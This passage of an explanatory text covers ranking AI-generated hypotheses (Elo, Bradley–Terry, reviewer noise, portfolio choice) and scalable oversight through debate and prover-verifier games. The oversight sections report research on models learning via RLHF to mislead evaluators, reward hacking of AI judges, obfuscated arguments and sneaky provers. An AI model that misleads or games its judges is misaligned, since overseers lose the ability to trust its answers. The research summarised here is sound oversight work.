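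### Turning pairs into a ranking

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each candidate i a positive strength qᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = qᵢ ÷ (qᵢ + qⱼ)

A candidate of strength 3 therefore beats one of strength 1 three times out of four. Given a table of results, a program searches for the strengths that make those results most probable. Two candidates can be ranked without being compared directly. If A beats B two times in three, and B beats C two times in three, the strengths are 4, 2 and 1, so A should beat C four times in five.

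The Elo system, which Arpad Elo designed for chess players, uses the same model on a different scale and updates the ratings after every match. If candidates i and j have ratings Rᵢ and Rⱼ, then i's expected score is

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

After the match, i's new rating is Rᵢ + K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one match can move a rating.

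Suppose a hypothesis rated 1,200 is matched against one rated 1,400, and K is 32. The lower-rated hypothesis has an expected score of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^0.5), or about 0.24. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and the higher-rated one loses the same number. If it loses, it drops only about 8 points, because a loss was the more likely result.

Elo ratings depend on the order of the matches, as noted in *SciArena* (2025), which describes a platform for comparing AI models on questions about scientific literature. Suppose two hypotheses start at 1,200, play each other twice and win once each. After the first match, the winner has 1,216 points and the loser 1,184. The loser then wins the rematch, gains 17.5 points because it was rated lower, and finishes three points ahead. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same two results would give them equal scores, so there is little reason to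 prefer Elo when all the results are already in.

### How many comparisons a ranking needs

With n candidates there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which for 1,000 candidates is almost half a million. Several methods need far fewer:

| Method | Comparisons for 1,000 candidates | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 999 | The best candidate, if the judge never makes a mistake |
| Five rounds of a Swiss tournament | 2,500 | Rough groups |
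| Efficient sorting | at least 8,530 | A full ranking, if the judge never makes a mistake |
| Every pair once | 499,500 | A full ranking in which many mistakes cancel out |

(A Swiss tournament pairs candidates that have similar records so far. The figure for sorting is log₂(n!), because n candidates have n! possible orders and each answer can at best halve the number that remain.)

Because real judges make mistakes, a few matches can't rate a candidate precisely. If a candidate plays ten matches against equally strong opponents whose ratings we already know, its rating will still be uncertain by about 215 points in either direction. A candidate with a 215-point lead would win 78% of its matches instead of half. Playing a hundred matches per candidate would narrow the uncertainty to about 68 points, but for 1,000 candidates that takes 50,000 comparisons.

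If an expert needed half an hour per comparison, even the five-round tournament would take 1,250 hours. So in practice AI models judge most of the matches. Extra matches won't correct a judge's consistent bias, such as one toward confident writing, just as repeated votes on a proof won't.

### The tournament inside Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist, whose leukaemia and liver proposals went on to laboratory tests, ranks its own hypotheses by comparing them in pairs. Gottweis and colleagues start each new hypothesis at an Elo rating of 1,200. In most matches, a language model compares two hypotheses in a single step. For the top-ranked hypotheses, it simulates a debate of several turns before picking a winner. The system tends to match similar hypotheses, and gives more matches to those that are new or near the top. It also summarises why hypotheses won or lost, and passes the summary to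 the components that write and revise hypotheses.

The best evidence that the Elo ratings reflect quality comes from GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer to each question was right 78.4% of the time. Rating hypotheses nobody has tested is very different, though, because GPQA questions have known answers and a model can pick the right one from what it has already read.

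Ratings also rose the longer the system ran. This is weaker evidence, because AI both wrote the hypotheses and awarded the points, so the rise may partly reflect hypotheses getting better at winning debates. Biomedical experts tended to prefer Co-Scientist's output to other models', but they compared outputs for only 11 research goals. Laboratories tested proposals from near the top of its lists, so nobody knows whether a hypothesis rated 1,600 is more likely to succeed in laboratory tests than one rated 1,300.

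### What 6,749 scientists thought of AI's hypotheses

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how scientists rate AI-generated ideas. The team collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They used a model to extract the puzzle behind each paper, removed text that revealed the authors' own hypotheses, and asked 26 language models to propose new ones. The preprints' authors, who knew the topics best, then each rated five AI hypotheses about their own puzzle on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their willingness to adopt them. After removing careless responses, the team had 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists.

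When the scientists decided whether to adopt an idea, they gave its probability of being true about two and a half times as much weight as its novelty or its feasibility. Highly cited scientists were less willing than others to adopt AI ideas, although they didn't rate the ideas' quality any lower.

Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues measured the similarity of two texts on a scale where 1 means practically the same content. For each 0.1 increase in similarity, the scientists rated an idea about a third of a point higher for probability, on a nine-point scale, and about a third of a point lower for novelty. Bao and colleagues call this a bias, which is only partly fair. The scientists had already tested their own hypotheses, so if the evidence supported them, a similar AI hypothesis was more likely to be true. But the scientists were more willing to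 adopt similar ideas even after the analysis controlled for their ratings of quality, and that does look like a preference for the familiar.

AI judges predicted the scientists' ratings poorly. None of the three models that Bao and colleagues tried had a correlation above 0.35 with the human ratings on any dimension, and the models gave nearly everything a score in the upper middle of the scale. The team also tested judges on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge picked the hypothesis the scientist had rated higher.

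| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research, a model that searches the web | 43 | 41 | 55 |
| Best ready-made preference model | 49 | 53 | 55 |
| Model trained on biologists' ratings | 69 | 62 | 67 |
| Model trained on social scientists' ratings | 64 | 62 | 67 |

Random guessing would score 50. The web-searching model probably fell below that because it often gave both hypotheses the same rating. The trained models learned from the scientists' earlier choices, using a version of the Bradley–Terry formula.

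For comparison, Bao and colleagues found that, among 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences, when one reviewer preferred one paper to another, a second reviewer agreed 61% of the time. The trained models did better, although predicting an author's rating of a short hypothesis is a different task from reviewing a paper. The untrained judges were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. But *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which AI-written reviews focused too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with experts' reviews, and this weakness may need deliberate correction.

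A model that imitates scientists' ratings will also reproduce their caution and preference for familiar ideas. Nobody in this study tested the hypotheses, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the ideas scientists liked would have worked.

### Why the top of a long list disappoints

The 61% agreement is a problem for anyone who picks the top of a long list. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus random noise, and that quality and noise follow bell curves with the same variance. We measure everything in standard deviations of true quality.

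Suppose that quality and scoring error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and measure both in standard deviations of quality. The best of 1,000 candidates will on average be 3.2 above the mean in quality. The highest score will on average be 4.6 above the mean, because scores vary more than quality does. On average, half of that lead is luck, so the top scorer's true quality will average only 2.3 above the mean.

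In general, if the noise has v times the variance of true quality, and the best of n candidates is on average m above the mean, then

expected true quality of the top scorer = m ÷ √(1 + v)

We can estimate v from how often two raters agree. If their noise is independent, they will pick the same candidate as the better of two with probability ½ + arcsin(1/(1 + v))/π. The table applies both formulas to 1,000 candidates.

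| Noise variance ÷ quality variance | How often two raters agree | True quality of the top scorer, one rating each | Average of four ratings each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 67% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 61% | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 53% | 1.0 | 1.8 |

If the conference reviewers are typical, the noise in their scores has about twice the variance of quality. The top scorer among 1,000 candidates would then be much worse than the best candidate in the pool, but still much better than a random pick.

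Generating more candidates is a poor remedy for noisy ratings. If true quality and rating error have equal variances and we have time for 4,000 ratings, rating 4,000 candidates once each would give a winner whose true quality is on average 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. Rating only 1,000 candidates four times each would raise that to 2.9. It would be better still to rate all 1,000 once and use the remaining 3,000 ratings on the leaders. Co-Scientist does roughly this by giving its leading candidates longer debates.

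People should also expect a top-ranked candidate to be worse than its score suggests. If two independent raters' scores correlate at 0.5, a sensible estimate of a candidate's quality is halfway between its score and the average score.

### What happened when people carried out the ideas

Averaging ratings won't help if all the raters overrate the same kind of idea. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) found such an error in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* by having people carry out research ideas that reviewers had already scored.

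The ideas were about ways of prompting language models. Human experts had written some of them for the team's earlier study, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the rest. Reviewers in that study, who didn't know which ideas came from the AI, rated the AI ideas higher. For the new study, 43 researchers each chose a topic and received a random idea from it. Nineteen of the ideas came from humans and 24 from the AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews.

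| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up scoring lower than the human ones, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. The researchers got their ideas at random, not because of high scores, so the drop can't be explained by luck inflating the scores of top-ranked ideas.

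A better explanation is that the first reviewers assumed the ideas would work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". After the experiments, reviewers could see that a method barely beat a simpler one or cost too much to run. Some AI proposals were also impractical, including one that called for a dataset that doesn't exist. Six included studies with human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving those six out didn't change the result. The researchers also spent less time on AI ideas, 94 hours against 113, although reviewers found the work equally faithful to the original proposals.

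The most worrying result for anyone who wants to rank ideas is that reviewers' ratings barely predicted how the research would turn out, even though the reviewers put real effort into them. The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after the research was done was −0.09 among AI ideas and 0.16 among human ones. For excitement among AI ideas, it was −0.32. With so few projects, a true correlation of 0.3 for the overall score is still possible.

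Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old, so the study is a poor guide to the quality of AI ideas today. But the reviewers were human experts, and there is no reason to think experts have become better at guessing the results of experiments. Carrying out the 43 ideas took around 4,400 hours. But where an AI agent can run the experiment cheaply, trying the ideas makes more sense than having a panel rate them.

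### Four thousand ideas, many of them the same

A long list may also contain far fewer ideas than it seems to. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the earlier study by Si's team, in which the AI wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic and the team removed duplicates and ranked the rest with a Swiss tournament. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 4,000 candidates is on average 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 200 is only 2.7 above it, so counting duplicates as candidates makes a search look much more thorough than it was.

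Programs usually find duplicates by turning each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and measuring how closely two vectors point in the same direction. This catches rewordings, but it can also treat "the drug raises blood pressure" and "the drug lowers blood pressure" as nearly the same idea because almost all the words match. It can also miss duplicates from different fields that use different vocabulary. An expert should look at the borderline pairs before anyone deletes either idea.

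Asking several models doesn't necessarily produce more varied hypotheses. When Bao and colleagues compared hypotheses about the same paper, those from models without step-by-step reasoning were the most similar to each other, even when the models came from different companies. Reasoning models covered a wider range. Running one system for longer also has limits. DeBardeleben describes an experiment by Pal and colleagues in which a system added ideas to a network for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, it was still producing new concepts, but they were no longer moving further from its starting point.

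Every model that Bao and colleagues tested was less likely to propose that something has no effect than human scientists, who rarely do so themselves. A hypothesis like "this common supplement does nothing for sleep" can be worth more than another proposed benefit, particularly if people are spending money on the supplement. Someone has to ask for such hypotheses explicitly, because a tournament can only rank the hypotheses that are entered in it.

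Published work shows signs of the same pattern. Bao and colleagues analyzed 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025 and found that the share of medicine and social science abstracts reporting no null result had been falling but rose after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The timing suggests that ChatGPT may have contributed, but other things also changed in those years.

### Choosing a portfolio

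Even without duplicates, the ten highest-scoring ideas may be a bad set to test because, as DeBardeleben warns, they may all depend on the same mistaken assumption.

For example, suppose a laboratory can test three of five drugs. Drugs A, B and C all act on one biological pathway, which has a 50% chance of being involved in the disease. If it is involved, each has a 60% chance of working. If it isn't, none will work. So each has a 30% chance overall. Drugs D and E act in unrelated ways, and each has a 20% chance of working.

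| Drugs tested | Expected number that work | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.9 | 47% |
| A, B and D | 0.8 | 54% |
| A, D and E | 0.7 | 55% |

Testing the three candidates with the highest scores gives the most successes on average, but also the highest chance of none. If the patients need one drug that works, the laboratory should test A, D and E. If each further success is worth as much as the first, as it might be for a batch of unrelated lemmas, the three highest-scoring candidates are the better choice.

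For longer lists, a simple procedure starts with the best candidate and repeatedly adds whichever one most increases the chance that the list contains at least one success. Here it picks A, then D and E. It doesn't always find the best set, but George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that, for problems of this kind, it achieves at least 63% of the best possible value.

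However, somebody has to know which candidates share an assumption. A tournament gives each candidate a single number, which doesn't show the 50% chance that the pathway has nothing to do with the disease.

### When the criteria disagree

One hypothesis can be more novel than another but less likely to be true. This complicates our assumption so far that candidates have one true order, which judges see imperfectly. DeBardeleben cites an experiment in which specially trained models wrote hypotheses that an AI judge scored as more feasible but less novel than those from ordinary prompting. Which hypotheses were better depends on how much the user valued feasibility over novelty.

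The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn listed five virtues that scientists look for in a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness (how much new research it leads to). *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer Kassem, 2026) explains that these virtues are imprecise and can conflict, so scientists can interpret and weigh them differently. Kuhn concluded that there is no unique algorithm for choosing between theories, and that two scientists can rationally make different choices.

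Okasha (2011), in *Theory choice and social choice*, pointed out that the situation may be worse. Choosing a theory by several criteria has the same form as choosing a policy by the votes of several people, with the criteria as the voters. Suppose three theories compare like this:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

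Candidate A ranks above B on two of the three criteria, B ranks above C on two, and C ranks above A on two. Majority voting across the criteria therefore produces a cycle and does not rank the three candidates.

Other rules have other faults. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three options, no rule for turning several rankings into a single consistent one can meet all of these conditions:

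- It works whatever the individual rankings are.
- If every criterion puts A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- Whether A comes above B depends only on how the criteria rank those two, and not on any third option.
- No single criterion always gets its way.

The third condition matters a great deal when an AI can easily add candidates. Suppose we rank theories on each of Kuhn's five virtues, giving two points for each first place and one for each second. Three virtues rank the theories A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Then A has 6 points, B has 7 and C has 2, so B wins. If we remove C, which is worse than B on every virtue, A beats B by three virtues to two. Under a rule like this, somebody could change which serious theory wins by adding poor ones to the list.

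If Arrow's theorem applies to theories, then there is no acceptable algorithm for choosing between them, whereas Kuhn's problem was that there were many. The main solution, which *Theory choice and social choice* takes from the economist Amartya Sen, is to use more information than rankings contain. Arrow's rules can use only the fact that one theory is simpler than another, not how much simpler it is or whether its advantage in simplicity outweighs its disadvantage in accuracy.

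For example, the description lengths of the pendulum equations measure simplicity and accuracy in the same unit, bits. This let us add the two, and T = a√L had the lowest total even though T = aL is simpler. Okasha connects Sen's idea to statistical methods like this one and to Bayesian reasoning, in which we use evidence to update the probabilities of theories.

Jacob Stegenga objected that adding information is not a convincing solution for choosing theories. It's hard to see what units would measure fruitfulness, or how many of them a given amount of simplicity would be worth. Michael Morreau objected that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to important cases, because a criterion can rank a given set of theories in only a few ways. For example, the ranking of Ptolemy's and Copernicus's astronomy by simplicity doesn't change from one day to the next. A rule for choosing theories therefore doesn't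 have to work for every imaginable ranking. Okasha has replied to both.

Morreau's point is persuasive when the choice is between two or three famous theories. It helps less with a pool of AI-generated candidates, because whoever writes the rule doesn't know what will be in the pool, so the rule has to work for nearly any mixture.

An AI judge that picks the better candidate in each match of a tournament must still weigh novelty against feasibility, and its weights can change from one match to the next without anyone noticing. It would be more transparent to rank the candidates separately on each criterion, discard any candidate that another one beats on all of them, and let people choose among the rest. People will disagree about the weights, as Kuhn thought they could, but they will be able to see what they disagree about.

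### Scoring a problem's importance before its solution

In mathematics, a candidate's importance depends partly on how much people cared about the question. VibeMathed, an online catalogue of mathematical results to which AI contributed, tries to quantify this. By early August 2026 it listed 510 results, all but 14 of them from that year, and few readers could go through so many without some guide to which ones matter.

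The catalogue scores each problem from 0 to 100 by how much mathematicians cared about it before anyone solved it. Fame, citations, decades of attempts and consequences for other mathematics raise the score. Difficulty or age alone doesn't, and neither does an elegant solution or press coverage. To keep scores comparable, the editors fixed the scores of some problems as reference points, and the scoring instructions place every other problem relative to them:

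| Score | Example |
|---|---|
| 100 | Riemann hypothesis |
| 85–90 | Goldbach's conjecture, twin primes |
| 65 | Jacobian conjecture |
| 40 | Erdős's unit distance conjecture in the plane |
| 10 | A typical numbered Erdős problem |
| 5 | A conjecture that a program generated |

Scoring the problem and ignoring the solution is clever because a company can't raise the score with a press release, and mathematicians can often agree on how well known a conjecture was while still arguing about the proof. The catalogue separately records how well each result has been checked, so an important problem with a doubtful solution doesn't look settled.

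The scale measures reputation, though, and a result can matter for other reasons. In 1736 Leonhard Euler showed that nobody could walk through Königsberg crossing each of its seven bridges exactly once. The problem was a local puzzle and would have scored close to zero, but his method was the beginning of graph theory. If one of the hundreds of AI proofs in the catalogue contains an idea like that, its score won't reflect the idea's importance, and a reader who starts at the top of the list may never reach the proof.

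New questions fare even worse on this scale. The instructions give machine-generated conjectures a score of about 5, which is reasonable as long as most of them are dull. But an AI that proposed a deep conjecture and then proved it would also score about 5, because mathematicians wouldn't have had time to become interested in it. The scale doesn't cover new definitions or axiom systems, which may not answer any existing question.

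We also can't add the scores up, because the scale only puts problems in order. It doesn't establish how many typical Erdős problems are worth one Riemann hypothesis. Someone comparing two AI systems by their total scores would have to assume such a number, and could make either system win by including enough small results.

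## Judging arguments that the human judge could not have produced

Someone who ranks or referees a candidate theory can usually follow it, given enough time. But an AI may draw on far more knowledge than its judge has when it writes a theory, and then extra time may not help. Researchers call the search for ways to supervise such systems scalable oversight.

Developers often reward models for answers that a judge approves of, so the judge's ignorance matters more than it would if training rewarded only correct answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they rate highly more common. Developers also use ratings from AI judges. In both cases, a wrong answer that looks correct to the judge earns the same reward as a correct one.

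### More convincing but no more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that, on programming tasks, RLHF raised human evaluators' approval rate by 14.3 percentage points but barely improved correctness. Evaluators accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs before RLHF and 47.9% afterwards. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In one of its tests, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) after RLHF.

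AI judges have the same weakness. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had small language models answer school mathematics problems, judge their own answers without an answer key, and train on the verdicts. In the main experiment, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. Judges from other companies accepted many of the same wrong answers. A panel of three judges that accepted an answer only if all three did still accepted 55% of the wrong ones.

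Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by stopping it from writing out its reasoning. When a model could reason step by step and got 84% of the problems right, the gap between accepted and correct answers was only about 9 points. The gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, because only wrong answers can be wrongly accepted. Training on approval is therefore most dangerous where an AI usually fails, as it may on the hardest research problems.

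One remedy is to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the model's. This cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%, because it could then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. But this judge could solve about 93% of the problems by itself, and the method doesn't protect a judge who can't solve the problem. It also requires answers that can be directly compared, and two correct proofs of a theorem can look completely different.

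### How a debate narrows to one step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two equally capable AI models argue in front of a human judge, who picks the winner. Training rewards each model for winning, which encourages it to point out any flaws it finds in the other's argument.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose one model, Alice, claims that there are 26 primes below 100, and another, Bob, disagrees. (There are 25.) The judge doesn't want to test a hundred numbers, so the debate goes like this:

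1. Alice splits the total into 15 primes below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99.
2. Bob disputes the 11. Alice splits it into 6 from 50 to 74 and 5 from 75 to 99.
3. Bob disputes the 5. Alice splits it into 2 from 75 to 87 and 3 from 88 to 99.
4. Bob disputes the 3. Alice splits it into 2 from 88 to 93 and 1 from 94 to 99.
5. Bob disputes the 2. Alice splits it into 1 from 88 to 90 and 1 from 91 to 93.
6. Bob disputes the last figure, and Alice has to name the prime. Alice names 91.
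7. The judge works out that 91 is 7 × 13, and Bob wins.

Alice's counts for the two halves have to add up to her total, so if the total is false, at least one of the counts is too, and Bob chooses a half with a false count every time. If Alice had given the correct total of 25 and split it correctly, Bob would have had no false count to choose. Each split halves the range, so a dispute about the primes below a trillion would take only about 40 splits. The judge would only have to add numbers and check whether a single number is prime.

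Debaters can narrow down a dispute about a proof in the same way. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They continue until they disagree about a single inference. The inference might be that free functors are unique because they are left adjoints of forgetful functors, and both left adjoints and forgetful functors are unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the conclusion follows. Because Alice claimed that this was the first mistake, she can't switch to a different lemma after losing the point.

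Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, with good reason. The inference would fail if "unique" meant slightly different things in two of the premises, and a judge who didn't know the subject would depend on the other model to notice.

### The argument from complexity theory

To find out how much a debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. They then asked which questions it could settle with more and more help:

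| Help for the judge | Questions it can settle | Name of the class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Those it can answer alone | P |
| One model offers an answer | Those with an answer it can check | NP |
| A second model replies | Those where the first model has a move that survives every reply | Σ₂P |
| The models take many turns | Those a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes | PSPACE |

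PSPACE contains very hard problems, such as perfect play in any board game with a limited number of moves. A novice can't tell whether a professional's Go move is good, but can watch two strong players finish the game and then count the score.

The judge may not have to read much of the debate either. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads only Bob's pointer, the result of that step and its two inputs. For a computation with s steps, that is log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps.

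These results assume that the judge never gets a small step wrong, and that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Real models have limited computing power and make mistakes, so Irving and colleagues describe their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as something to test in each setting.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob could work out which half was false. Suppose instead that Alice claims a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Alice splits the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither range contains one. Bob can run a quick test which shows that the number isn't prime, so one of the two claims must be false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find them, so Bob has to guess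 which claim is false. After ten splits, the chance that every guess was right is less than one in a thousand. The judge will almost certainly end up checking a true statement and decide for Alice.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported what it called the obfuscated arguments problem in debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater starts with a false answer and picks a supporting claim that has about a 50% chance of being true, then supports that claim in the same way. After many rounds, the argument almost certainly contains a false claim, but even the debater who made it doesn't know which claim is false.

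The judge can't reject every long argument, because honest ones can be long too. Suppose one argument has 1,000 correct steps and another has 999 correct steps and one false one. A judge who checks 50 random steps of each has a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong with either. In both debates, the opponent says there must be a mistake somewhere but can't point to one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't overturn its conclusion.

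They also expect the problem to limit other ways of breaking up a hard question. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes factored cognition, in which a person divides a task into subtasks small enough to do in a manageable time. Amplification automates this. Beth Barnes explained in an interview with AXRP (2021) that developers train a model to do small subtasks as a person would, then train a second model to imitate that person working with the first, and so on. Somebody still has to be able to tell when the answer to a subtask is wrong. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that an AI's own reasoning may be short while the version a person could check is too long for the AI to write out.

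### Replacing accusations with probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to solve this by no longer requiring Bob to find the flaw. Roughly, the debate works like this:

1. Alice, the prover, splits the main claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. Alice picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
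4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge. Alice earns more the further off Bob's probabilities were, but only for getting the direction right.

Suppose Alice splits the possible factors of the 600-digit number into ten ranges. Bob doesn't know which range contains the smaller factor, so he gives each a 90% chance of not containing it. Alice doesn't know either, and will probably pick a range without it, where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If Alice then splits that range into ten, Bob will be off by about 0.01, so she gains almost nothing from the trick.

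Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice is dishonest in this game, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward according to how often her answers are right, and it doesn't take vastly more computing than she uses. They also prove that if Alice is honest, she can win whatever Bob does, as long as she can answer every smaller claim correctly and the argument is stable.

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. The lower ρ is, the sturdier the argument. For example:

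| Argument | ρ |
|---|---|
| Most studies of a drug show that it works (66 of 99) | about 4 |
| Most studies of a drug show that it works (50 of 99) | 50 |
| A proof with 1,000 steps, all of them necessary | 1,000 |

In the first case, 17 of the 66 favourable studies (about one in 3.9) would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, whereas in the second a single bad study is enough.

The stability condition is reasonable for empirical science, where a good theory usually has several independent lines of evidence. It is a severe restriction in mathematics, because a standard proof fails if any necessary step does. Bob can defeat even a correct proof by assigning low probabilities to many of its steps, so the protocol will reject some good arguments to avoid accepting bad ones. This loss matters less in mathematics because a proof assistant can check every step without anyone following the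 argument.

The theory's original authors had defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and a version from July 2026 lists them as co-authors.

The corrected protocol still has weaknesses. It limits dishonesty only on average across many questions, and Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. If Alice splits each claim into q parts, the bound on Bob's computing also contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

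*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the first two weaknesses with a simpler game. Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument depends too much on a few claims. Otherwise, he examines one of the smaller claims, picked at random with probabilities that depend on the argument. If Alice falsely claims that a majority of 99 studies support a drug, and lists 66 as supporting it, at most 49 actually do. At least 17 of those listed therefore don't, so a random pick finds one about 26% of the time, and ten picks find at least one about 95% of the time.

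Each further level of splitting multiplies the work by about ρ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, Bob needs on the order of a thousand debates, while checking everything would mean examining 99⁵ (about 9.5 billion) claims. Honesty is now the best strategy for both sides on every question, whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that can only ask people for verdicts on individual claims can do substantially better. For a proof in which every step matters, ρ is as large as the number of parts, so the method saves no work.

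### One critique may be enough

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a much simpler procedure on programming problems and logic puzzles. One AI proposes an answer, a critic agrees or objects, and a weaker AI judges whether the answer is correct. In three of the five model pairings, the critic clearly helped, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and rebuttals added nothing measurable.

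In the other two pairings, the critic was about as bad as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. These judges also checked less once they had a critic, and took its objections on trust. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but anyone who plans to use an AI critic can first test it on problems with known answers, to measure whether it tells right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does and whether the judge checks less when it is there.

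Scientists can also judge AI critiques directly. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They averaged under ten minutes per criticism, far less work than refereeing a paper. About 26% of the issues came up only in the AI reviews, but the AI reviewers repeated each other much more than the human reviewers did.

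A critic can also make it safer to train a model on a judge's approval. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as its judge. With no critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When the same model also learned to write critiques for the judge, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%.

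The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because people who don't have the answers can't tell when to stop training. But the critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early experiments, its critiques got longer and longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. A limit of 150 words or less fixed this, but ruled out objections that need more space. The judge assessed only final answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model's reasoning improved.

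### Training models to write proofs that others can check

Another approach is to train models to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes a game in which a helpful prover gets a reward for correct solutions that convince a verifier, and a sneaky prover gets a reward for incorrect solutions that convince it. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The training has succeeded when the helpful prover is always correct and convincing and the sneaky prover can't fool the verifier.

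Training a model to be both correct and easy to check can make it less accurate, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second learn to translate the finished solution into a form that is easier to check. This made solutions more legible without lowering accuracy, but the paper leaves tests with human readers for future work. As with pseudo-formalisation, the translator could also repair a gap in the solution without flagging the change.

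### Experiments with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics that few of them knew well. One topic was mirror life, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules. One group chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words each. Another group questioned a single AI that defended one of the statements, true or false, a setup researchers call consultancy.

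| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

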